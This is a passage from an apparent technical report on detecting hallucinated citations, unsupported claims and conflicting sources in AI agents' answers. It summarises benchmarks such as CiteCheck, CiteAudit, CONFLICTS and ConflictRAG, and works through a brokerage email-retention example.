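For example, an agent might cite "Electronic Records Retention in Brokerage Firms" when the (invented) title is "Retention of Electronic Records in Brokerage Firms". The titles share six of seven words, so *T* is 0.86. With the right authors and year, the score is 91 and the reference is confirmed. With the wrong year, the score drops to 71. But a reference with a perfect title, the right authors and a completely wrong year scores exactly 80, so a confirmed reference can still have the wrong year.

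Naser used this method to check 69,557 references from ten models, mostly the smaller or cheaper ones from each company. The models answered without searching. Some prompts asked for recent papers in one of four academic fields, some asked for seminal papers, and others gave the model a list to choose from. Naser classed references that scored below 80 as hallucinated. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 26.6% in AI and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering, where less of the literature is freely available online.

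All ten models hallucinated more often when asked for recent papers (74.1%) than for seminal ones (55.0%). Both rates are much higher than most of the models' overall rates, presumably because the overall rates include the prompts that supplied a list.

Naser found no invented references in a control group of 3,030 answers and concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for references. But the control prompt told the models not to cite anything, so the result is little evidence of what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids citations.

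Invented references also tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as the made-up answers in the previous section did. Titles that appeared in only one of a model's three runs matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared in at least two. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles that only one model produced to 95.6% for titles that three or more produced.

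Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference, without searching a database. Its 27 features include the number of authors, the length of the title and whether the reference includes a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Its AUC was 0.876. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random hallucinated reference as riskier than a random confirmed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Naser also tested the classifier on each model's references after leaving that model out of the training data. The average AUC in these tests was 0.834, with a range from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini, so a firm can't assume that the classifier will work equally well on its own agent.

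It is also unclear what the classifier learned. Hallucinated references had fewer authors on average, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. Since author overlap is part of the matching score, some references counted as hallucinated may be real works with author lists that were hard to match. The classifier is an easy way to decide which references to look up first, one of the uses Naser suggests, but it can't establish that a reference is fake.

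### Why "not found" should mean "needs checking"

The hallucination rates Naser reports depend heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 29,028 references that scored below 80, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a language model with web search check 75 of the references in that range, and it judged 71 to be real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 56.8% to 22.8%. So most of the references that Naser calls hallucinated probably point to real works, though some of their details may be wrong.

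Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, avoid this problem by giving their checker no "fabricated" label. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs in answer to three research-level questions. Their check has two stages:

1. A language model extracts every citation from the proof.
2. A program searches the preprint server arXiv for each one. If an author's surname appears in one of the top three results, or at least half the words in the title match, it marks the citation as verified. Otherwise, it marks it "needs web check".

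The program verified 16 of the 22 citations and marked the other six for checking. Five of the six came from a question on which other models had invented lemmas and apparently a whole paper, so they were reasonable to check. But the researchers did not confirm that any of the six was fabricated. They couldn't find one of them, a set of lecture notes from 2009, but didn't conclude that the notes had never existed. Lecture notes, books and older articles are often missing from a preprint server.

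The lenient matching also let an error through. One proof cited a real paper but gave the mathematician D. C. Ravenel the initials J. H., and the program verified the reference because the surname matched. Stricter matching would have caught this, but it would also have flagged more references for checking that were in fact correct.

Software may also fail to find a real work because it lacks access to it. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. An earlier review by one of the researchers had identified 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57 (one tool reported another 19 without naming them). After the researchers logged in to a university library, the coding agent Codex found 82 articles, up from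 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

Looking up a known title is easier than finding every article that uses a phrase, so a citation checker should do better than this. But paywalls and websites that refuse automated requests could still block some of its lookups. One publisher's site blocked Claude Code from articles that anyone can read for free. At a brokerage, the checker couldn't distinguish an internal policy it has no permission to open from one the agent made up.

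### Comparing the details

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a checker that treats wrong details separately from invented works. It searches several databases in turn and then the web, and accepts a candidate if its title is close enough to the one in the reference. For this it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

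A language model then compares the reference with the record and scores it from 0 to 10. References that score 7.25 or more are "exact", those below 1.25 are "major" hallucinations (no matching work exists), and those in between are "minor" ones (the work exists but some details are wrong). The researchers chose these thresholds using 190 references and tested the system on 792 others.

The full set contained 982 physics references. The researchers left 356 unchanged, had GPT-4o-mini alter details in 300, and had it turn 326 into references to plausible papers that don't exist. CiteCheck's F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 98.3% for invented papers but 81.7% for wrong details. The best general-purpose model they tested, with web search and worked examples, scored 94.3% and 76.6%.

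Wrong details are harder to detect because many differences are harmless. For instance, a preprint and the published article may have different years, or one reference may give initials where another gives full names. But a citation can also pair a real link with the title of a paper that doesn't exist. CiteCheck has a second model review these cases, because a check that only tested whether the link works would pass them.

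Physics also suits this kind of check because about 85% of the original references led to arXiv, where records are open and easy to search. Company policies could be much harder to check. If P1 and P2 were titled "Email Retention Policy 2022" and "Email Retention Policy 2025", the titles would differ by one character in 27, making them 96% similar. A fuzzy search could easily accept one in place of the other, though they set different retention periods. For internal documents, a firm would do better to match the exact document number and version.

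In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule. They treat a reference as fake if any field is inconsistent with the record, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints that later appeared in a journal. An invented paper and a real paper with the wrong author therefore get the same label. They tested their own system and seven others on two sets of references. The first had 6,086 references, of which they had deliberately altered 2,500. The second had 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 had errors that the researchers confirmed by hand.

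The table shows five of the systems. Each cell gives the result on the altered set, then on the real-world set. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the published counts, is the share of correct references that the system flagged.

| System | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 94.7% → 74.9% | 97.1% → 95.1% | 4% → 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.6% → 46.0% | 75.2% → 75.2% | 14% → 14% |
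| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 21.0% | 91.4% → 78.4% | 0% → 48% |
| GPTZero | 74.4% → 19.9% | 72.4% → 72.4% | 17% → 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% → 31.6% | 99.0% → 74.7% | 94% → 26% |

Precision fell for all five, but for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had the same recall and false-alarm rate on both sets, and its precision fell only because 14% of the real-world references were faulty, compared with 41% in the altered set. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the altered set but nearly half of those in the real-world set. The researchers suggest that real references are harder because they are noisier and often incomplete.

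Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are a realistic substitute for real errors because GPTZero caught the same share of both. That comparison leaves out the correct references, on which GPTZero's false-alarm rate nearly tripled. A firm that tests a checker only on references it has altered could badly underestimate how many false flags its reviewers will receive.

GPTZero's false-alarm rate is also a reason to value the independent confirmation in the KPMG case, although the rate comes from Shi and colleagues' comparison of GPTZero with their own system.

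An investigation into why the general-purpose models did poorly found that a model told to search the web doesn't reliably do so, and that users often can't see where its evidence came from. An agent's claim that it verified its references is therefore weak evidence without a record of its searches.

### Reading the cited passage

CiteCheck and CiteAudit don't test whether a work supports the sentence that cites it. Khajavi and colleagues leave that to separate research, including Wu and colleagues' 2025 framework for assessing how well language models cite medical references. The basic method is to apply the support scoring from the previous section to the cited passage alone.

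The cited passage has to be the one that supports the claim. If the citation points to a specific paragraph, the checker can compare the claim with a short text instead of searching a whole 60-page policy. But a paragraph citation is also easier to get wrong, since the support may be in the next paragraph.

Models can misjudge what a real article is about even when they have the full text. In the study by Al Kalbani and colleagues, three tools running on mid-2026 models received all 102 articles. The earlier review found that 18 of them discussed the Spanish plume substantially and 84 mentioned it only in passing. All three tools identified the 18 correctly, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. An agent that makes this mistake could easily cite an article for a subject the article barely discusses. However, two experts who scored the tools'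 written summaries found them largely accurate, so the mistake doesn't imply that most of an agent's statements would be wrong.

Some misuse of sources takes expert knowledge to notice. In one of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, the model used a formula in a setting where it doesn't hold. The citation was genuine and the formula was in the literature, so a lookup found nothing wrong. Comparing the proof with the cited text might not have helped either, unless the checker also compared the theorem's conditions with the problem's.

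A firm that checks only citations will also miss problems in claims that have no citation. None of the eight proofs was correct, and each relied on at least one important claim with no proof or source. One introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The researchers searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a judge model assess each sentence that contained one. All five sentences that the judge flagged were real problems, but they came from only four of the proofs. In the other four, the model had made its unsupported assumption without using any such phrase.

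### How a model decides to add a citation

Readers tend to assume that a citation shows where a statement came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tested this assumption by looking inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model also used the document to produce the statement. A citation would be correct but not faithful if, for example, a model learned in training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, answered from memory, and cited a document that happens to contain the same fact.

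They gave the model simple factual questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. The effect of a patch is

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

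where each term is the strength of that preference in the run named. A value of 1 means that the copied part fully restored the tendency to cite.

Many parts of the model contributed to citation, and no single part controlled it. An important early step was matching a name in the document, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence than the researchers expected. They could change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

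This suggests that the decision to cite can run alongside the process that produces the answer without depending on it. In the retention answer, the agent might have taken claim 3 from general knowledge and cited P2 because both P2 and the question mention customer e-mails. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers studied one small model and did not trace how it produces its answers, so they couldn't measure how much the two processes overlap. When they strengthened the same parts on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so the two processes don't seem fully separate.

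For someone checking a claim, it matters little whether the model used the cited passage, because a passage that supports the claim is evidence even if the model answered from memory. Whether the model used it matters more for people who treat a citation as a reason not to read the passage.

The same applies to the source list that the FSI-AgentGov *Template* requires for every flagged output. For the retention answer, the list would contain P1 and P2, which both exist. Even if it gave their titles and dates correctly, claim 2 would still be false and claim 3 would still have no support. If software builds the list from a log of the documents the agent retrieved, invented entries and wrong dates should be rare, but a reviewer would still have to open the policies to find out what they support.

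## Detecting sources that disagree

Conflicting sources are the other trigger in the FSI-AgentGov *Template*, and a check for support can miss them, as it did with claim 1 of the retention answer. To find them, a checker has to compare the sources with each other, or look for sources that contradict a claim as well as sources that support it.

### What only looks like a conflict

Not every difference between sources is a conflict. Often they answer slightly different questions or put the same answer in another form.

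| Difference | Example | Why both can be right |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 258 people had visited the space station by May 2022; 279 had by March 2024 | The number grew |
| Scope | Six years for trading records; seven years for customer e-mails | The rules cover different records |
| Definition | The biggest airport is King Fahd; it is Atlanta | One has the most land, the other the most passengers |
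| Unit | 72 months; six years | The lengths are equal |
| Detail | The Titanic sailed in April 1912; it sailed on 10 April 1912 | One date is more precise |

Conflicts are harder to judge when sources have different dates. Two sources can give different totals for visitors to the space station and both be correct when published, but only the newer total is the right answer to how many people have visited so far.

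Short extracts make false conflicts more likely. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for "When did Toyota first come?", which returned snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. The researchers therefore used longer passages from each page.

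### The conflict types in CONFLICTS

Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 search queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled each query independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers also specified the response they want for each type of conflict, based on how a person would typically answer.

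| Type | Queries | Example | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
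| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest information; mentioning older figures is optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

Cattan and colleagues count 297 of the queries as conflicting, but only 182 are conflicts in the sense used here. The rest have complementary answers, which can all be right. Neither figure shows how often sources conflict in general, because the researchers took their queries from collections likely to produce disagreement.

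*Outdated information* and *misinformation* can look the same. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes them by whether each source was true at some point. P1 was correct until P2 took effect in March 2025, so their conflict comes from outdated information. The desired response is "seven years", perhaps with a note about the earlier rule.

### Disagreement with what the model learned in training

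A document can also disagree with what the model learned in training. Detecting this requires a different check, because there is no second document to compare it with.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each question twice, once from memory and once with the retrieved documents. A language model then compares the two answers, and if they differ, the system relies on the documents. On 100 questions, this check had a precision of 84% and a recall of 77%.

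In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR). They trained two encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure their similarity. One encoder gives similar numbers to statements on the same subject, even if they contradict each other, while the other does so only if they assert the same fact. TCR uses both to compare the question with the retrieved passage, and treats a high subject score with a low fact score as a sign of conflict. A third score estimates whether the model can answer from memory. The model receives all three scores as extra input when it writes its answer.

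On statements that the researchers generated from Wikidata facts, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 71.2% for a prompted model. In a more realistic test, where it received one page from a Google search, TCR with the same underlying model answered 54.8% of questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the best competing system.

According to the paper's abstract, TCR also reduced the cases where a misleading passage overrode the model's correct memory. But the results table marks lower values of that measure as better and shows it rising from 19.5 to 61.9 in one test, so either the label or the claim must be wrong.

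When the third score was high, the models replaced their own answer with the passage's in only about 4% of cases. At a brokerage, a model might therefore confidently rely on an old industry rule from its training and ignore P2. Comparing documents with what the model learned in training wouldn't help with claim 2 either, because the training data is unlikely to include an internal amendment.

### Detection step by step

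Systems combine or skip some steps, but the full procedure for finding conflicts between documents is:

1. Group the passages that answer the same question.
2. Extract the answer from each passage.
3. Compare the answers in pairs.
4. Classify each difference as harmless or as a type of conflict.
5. Flag the output for review, with a reason code for the conflict, or resolve the conflict automatically.

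The first three steps give this result for the retention answer:

| Question | P1 | P2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the firm keep customer e-mails? | Six years | Seven years | The answers differ |
| When does the period start? | When the account closes | No answer | Nothing to compare |
| Who may approve early deletion? | No answer | No answer | Nothing to compare |

In the fourth step, the checker should detect that P2 is newer and classify the difference as outdated information. It finds no conflict over claim 2, the false one, because only P1 states when the period starts.

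Extracting short answers also helps people. Cattan and colleagues gave annotators a model-written answer for each search result to help them quickly see whether the results agreed. They told the annotators to treat these answers as optional hints, since the model might have made them up.

### The cost of comparing pairs

Checking every pair among *n* passages takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Each passage can pair with *n* − 1 others, and the division by 2 is needed because *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice. Five passages make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190.

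Wang and colleagues paid $34 to have a language model judge 5,000 pairs, or about 0.7 cents per pair. At that price, a question with five passages costs 7 cents to check and one with twenty costs about $1.30. To save money, they first run a small classifier on an ordinary processor and send a pair to the language model only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
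|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $34.00 |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 90.8% | $12.80 |
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | $0 |

The combination cuts the cost by 62% but loses more than four percentage points of accuracy, which leaves it only slightly more accurate than the free classifier. For a firm that reviews important documents, checking every pair with a language model may well be worth the extra cost.

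If software extracts the answers first, it can group identical ones and compare only those that differ. Twenty passages with three different answers then need three comparisons instead of 190.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each claim in the agent's output with each document. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. With four claims and twenty documents, this takes 80 comparisons. The method finds only conflicts about claims the agent made, which suits a flag on the output because an expert may not need to review disagreements the answer doesn't mention. But it can miss a conflict that the agent should have mentioned but didn't.

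Giving a model all the documents at once is quicker, but according to Liu and colleagues, it often lowers accuracy because models merge or overlook contradictory details in long texts.

### Artificial and natural conflicts

Detectors score well on conflicts that researchers create themselves. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o insert contradictions into passages for ordinary questions, and their detector had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 85.6%, for an F1 of 88.7%. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose documents naturally differ, the F1 fell to 83.4%, and the share of pairs given the right conflict type fell from 74.3% to 65.7%.

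The precision figure also depends on how common conflicts were in the test. The published results imply that about 42% of the pairs conflicted and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. If only 5% of a firm's pairs conflicted, fewer than half of the flags would be correct. Mistakes also add up over pairs, as they do over claims. Five passages that all agree form ten pairs, and the chance of at least one false flag among them could be as high as about 40%.

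Liu and colleagues combined several existing datasets into a test of 2,293 claims, each paired with a set of documents. Overall precision was 98.0% and recall was 90.1%, but the results varied by kind of conflict.

| Dataset | Source of the conflicts | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Altered passages | 90.6% | 0% |
| MacNoise (two versions) | Added false passages | 88.3% and 94.0% | 4% and 6% |
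| AmbigDocs | Ambiguous questions | 84.2% | 0% |
| ConflictingQA | Web pages on contested questions | 93.5% | 16% |

The false-alarm rate was highest for real web pages about contested questions, though that rate is based on only 79 claims without a conflict. One AmbigDocs question asks for the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, and the documents may give figures from different dates. The benchmark counts this as a conflict, so a checker can score well by flagging differences that a reviewer would call harmless.

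Some of the apparent mistakes were faults in the test. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves, such as an article that first suggests cats may read human emotions and later denies it.

Natural conflicts are much harder to find when they are rare. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for contradictions. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those 44 contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts have such a contradiction. On a separate test set of natural contradictions, CLAIRE's AUC was 0.751, the best of the automatic systems they tested. More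 than half of the contradictions in that set were numerical, and in many of those the numbers differed by just one, often in a year.

Newer models still often misidentify the type of conflict. The best model Cattan and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type for 65.3% of the queries in CONFLICTS. When Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of those queries in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%.

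They also took 96 queries without a conflict and rewrote one source for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these as misinformation. It gave 71.9% of them some label other than "no conflict", but did the same for 25.0% of the unaltered versions. A firm that sent every case with such a label to an expert would catch more planted errors than one that sent only those labelled misinformation, but its experts would also review a quarter of the sound cases.

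The order of the sources also affected the model's labels. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the sources, the model changed its label for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they reran the same test.

### Detecting a conflict and answering correctly

An agent can notice a conflict and still give the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compared the final answers of several systems that used the same documents and model, GPT-4o-mini. One system, the entailment filter, uses an entailment classifier to find contradictory passages, then answers from the passages that agree. Another, the prompted method, uses a language model to find, classify and resolve the conflicts in one step. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct.

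| System | ConflictQA | Inserted conflicts | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Entailment filter | 57.8% | 61.5% | 55.1% |
| Prompted method | 63.1% | 65.3% | 60.5% |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |

ConflictRAG gave the most correct answers in all three tests, but about three in ten were still wrong. Better detection would hardly change that, since a perfect detector would have raised the score on AmbigQA by only about two points. Even for questions without an inserted conflict, 23.4% of the answers were wrong. ConflictRAG's format may also raise the judge's scores, which fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points when the researchers removed the notes about conflicts.

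On CONFLICTS, when Gemini 2.5 Flash wasn't told the type of conflict, it included the correct answer 92.1% of the time for queries with a single correct one, but presented its answer the way the researchers wanted for only 65.7% of all queries. Telling it the correct type raised the second figure to 88.0% and left the first about the same (91.7%).

An answer can also contain the right fact alongside a wrong one. When asked about season 5 of *Prison Break*, a model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April 2017 and also that it was released on 30 May 2017. A test that checks only for the correct date would count this answer as a success.

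The benefit is smaller when a model has to predict the type itself. In the test by Khatri and colleagues, predicted types raised the share of suitable responses from 87.9% to 91.6% according to one judge model. According to another, the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Resolving a conflict or showing it to a person

The main argument for resolving conflicts automatically is that there are so many of them. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 25% of open-domain questions lead to contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. A firm's own policies probably conflict less often than web sources do, but if experts had to review every conflict, they would still spend much of their time on ones with an obvious answer, such as a conflict between a current policy and the expired version it replaced.

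Automatic correction can also work fairly well. When Liu and colleagues told four models about the conflicts in their answers and asked them to try again, the models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed only 2% to 4% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The test was multiple-choice, so the correct answer was always among the options given to the models.

In one of the spoiled answers, a model's original answer was correct: it's legal to chew gum in Singapore but not to import or sell it. The answer changed because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictRAG has a similar weakness. It ranks sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents, and the consistency criterion can favour a majority that is wrong. In 200 factual conflicts, it chose the source that people considered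 correct 82.7% of the time.

The retention answer illustrates why it helps to show reviewers the conflict. A system that always prefers the newest source would take "seven years" from P2. P2 doesn't give a start date for the period, so the system would take the start date from P1 and produce claim 2, which is false. A reviewer who learns that the sources disagree about the period also learns that P1 is out of date, and so has reason to doubt anything that rests on P1 alone and to look for a later document.

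Some systems treat conflicts differently depending on how serious they are. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) keeps unresolved disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and uses it to decide whether to answer directly, mention the conflict or decline to answer. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) first tries to establish the cause, for instance whether the facts changed over time, and then decides whether to keep the conflicting passages, separate them or disclose the disagreement.

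For internal policies, the safest automatic rule is probably to resolve a conflict only when the firm's document register records that one version replaces another. A model's judgement of which version is current is less reliable, because a policy may lack the phrases that may help models recognise old text. Khatri and colleagues found that removing publication dates made no measurable difference to how well models classified conflicts, and suggest that models recognise old pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of".

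A system can tell the reader about a conflict even after resolving it. Removing the conflict notes from ConflictRAG's answers changed their correctness by only 1.3 points, so including them does little harm. Under the *Template*, though, a note wouldn't replace expert review.

### Sources that copy one another

Several sources may agree only because they all repeat the same one. Suppose the brokerage also has a staff handbook and an FAQ page that copied "six years" from P1. Three documents would then contradict P2, and a system that follows the majority would choose the outdated rule. A pairwise checker would count this one conflict as three.

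*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is in a sample of 200,000 English news articles. The software broke each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked two articles from different outlets when they shared at least 60% of the distinct sequences found in either one. It found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because many of the copied articles weren't in the sample.

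The researchers then tested how copied reports affect judge models, using false claims about invented people. With one report as evidence, the model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports attributed to different outlets, it accepted 90%. Adding a note that all the reports came from a single wire story made no significant difference to phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its rate.

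Removing copies from the judge's input helps it reject false claims. In a larger test with real articles, Metales and colleagues gave the judge only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

The software recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second test measures how many of the names in an article are missing from an earlier, similar one, since a reporter who gathered the facts independently will usually mention other people and places. This test separated rewritten copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of natural articles derived from the same source.

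A judge model can also check directly whether sources share an origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs the judge to group the cited sources by where their information comes from. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on one press release belong together, while two reporters who covered the same event separately count as independent. The answer passes if its sources have at least two separate origins.

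Sources can depend on each other without sharing any wording. For example, several medical papers may report on the same trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends that reviewers link such papers. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), language models can give these papers too much weight even when the models recognise that they report on the same trial.

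### The source that was never retrieved

The missing amendment conflicts with P1 on when the period starts, but a checker can't flag a conflict with a document it never received. If there is no flag, it means only that the checker found no disagreement among the documents it had.

Many fact-checking systems can miss conflicts between sources because they stop at the first passage that settles a claim. Semnani and colleagues give the example of a French nobleman, born in 1492, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. One Wikipedia article supports that date, and an ordinary check could end there. But a table in another article wrongly dates the title 23 years earlier. To find the conflict, a system has to keep searching after it finds support.

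CLAIRE alternates between searching and checking, so that what it learns from one passage can guide the next search. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice. But no search of a large collection can prove that a contradiction doesn't exist, and each extra document adds comparisons and chances for a false flag.

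A second agent may not help if it searches the same documents in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model or document collection can provide much less independent information than their number suggests. Three agents that all retrieved P1 and P2 would probably agree on claim 2. For internal policies, a register that links every policy to its amendments would be more useful than a second agent, because the software could fetch the amendment whenever an agent retrieves P1.

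## How often the flags catch factual errors

Even a checker that compared every claim with its sources perfectly would miss some factual errors, because a supported claim can be false. Nearly all published precision and recall figures for checkers measure how well they detect unsupported claims. The number of factual errors the flags catch also depends on how often supported claims are false and unsupported claims are true.

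### Support and truth

The table shows where each of the four claims in the retention answer falls and which ones the checker flagged based on each claim's highest support score.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Claims 1 and 4: no flag | Claim 2: no flag |
| Not supported | Claim 3: flag | None in this answer |

The checker was right about support in all four cases, but it missed the only factual error and flagged a true claim.

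To turn a support checker's recall into recall for factual errors, write *u* for the share of false claims that lack support, *r* for the share of those that the checker flags, and *a* for the share of false but supported claims that it flags by accident. Then

recall for factual errors = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *a*

Suppose 60% of an agent's false claims lack support, and the checker flags 80% of those and 5% of the false claims that have support. It catches 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50% of the factual errors, although its maker could truthfully advertise 80% recall on unsupported claims. The share of false claims that lack support, *u*, depends on the firm's documents. Nearly every false claim lacks support if the documents are accurate and complete, but more false claims will have a supporting source if old policies stay in the collection.

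*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a support score alone identifies false claims. Four small models wrote long answers to 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages, and the researchers labelled the claims for both truth and support. They ranked the claims with AlignScore, a model that scores how well a text supports a claim. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, AlignScore scored between 0.06 and 0.23. The prompt made the task harder than usual because it told the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. This probably produced many claims that, like claim 3, are true but unsupported.

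In another test, GPT-4o rewrote half the passages to include plausible mistakes, such as a wrong date or place. AlignScore scored −0.03, so it was useless for finding false answers.

The researchers' own method, FRANQ, estimates truth from support and the model's confidence:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

AlignScore estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. For long answers, the method estimates how likely a supported claim is to be true from the probability the model assigns to the claim's words when given the passages. For unsupported claims, it repeats this measurement without the passages to test the model's own knowledge. The researchers' main version scored between 0.18 and 0.35 on the long answers. It scored 0.48 on the altered passages, after they changed it to rely on the model's own knowledge for supported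 claims too.

FRANQ works better than a support score, but it still misses many errors. It wouldn't help with claim 2 because the model has no information about the internal amendment.

### Errors that a support check cannot see

As claim 2 shows, a support check passes a claim that repeats a wrong or outdated source when the document that would correct the source is missing. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about research reports, where a cited paper that is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked can support a claim that the wider scientific literature rejects.

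Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no claim to check. Suppose P2 also said that the firm must keep e-mails longer during a lawsuit. An answer that left this out could mislead an employee even if every sentence in it had support.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measure one kind of omission. They studied research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. Their software groups the retrieved passages by meaning and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. Each group that the agent ignored receives a penalty:

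penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups that the agent used / rank of the group

If an agent ignores a group of six passages ranked second but uses three less relevant groups, the penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. If the ignored group were ranked sixth and the agent still used three less relevant groups, the penalty would be 6 × 3 / 6 = 3. Dividing the sum of the penalties by the worst possible total gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Six agents scored between 0.10 and 0.48. The measure can't detect an omission when the agent never retrieved the relevant document, and it may penalise an agent for sensibly leaving out a minor point.

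### RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench

RAGTruth, the hand-marked benchmark described earlier, contains answers from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its labels are still useful for comparing checkers, but current agents may make different mistakes.

*MiniCheck* (2024) combined several existing datasets into a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. A small checker with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy on this benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost.

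*FaithBench* (2024) found much worse results when it tested twelve detectors on summaries that people had labelled. It reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty outputs a detector flags and the share of sound outputs it leaves alone. Flagging everything, or flagging at random, gives 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best with 57.7%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%.

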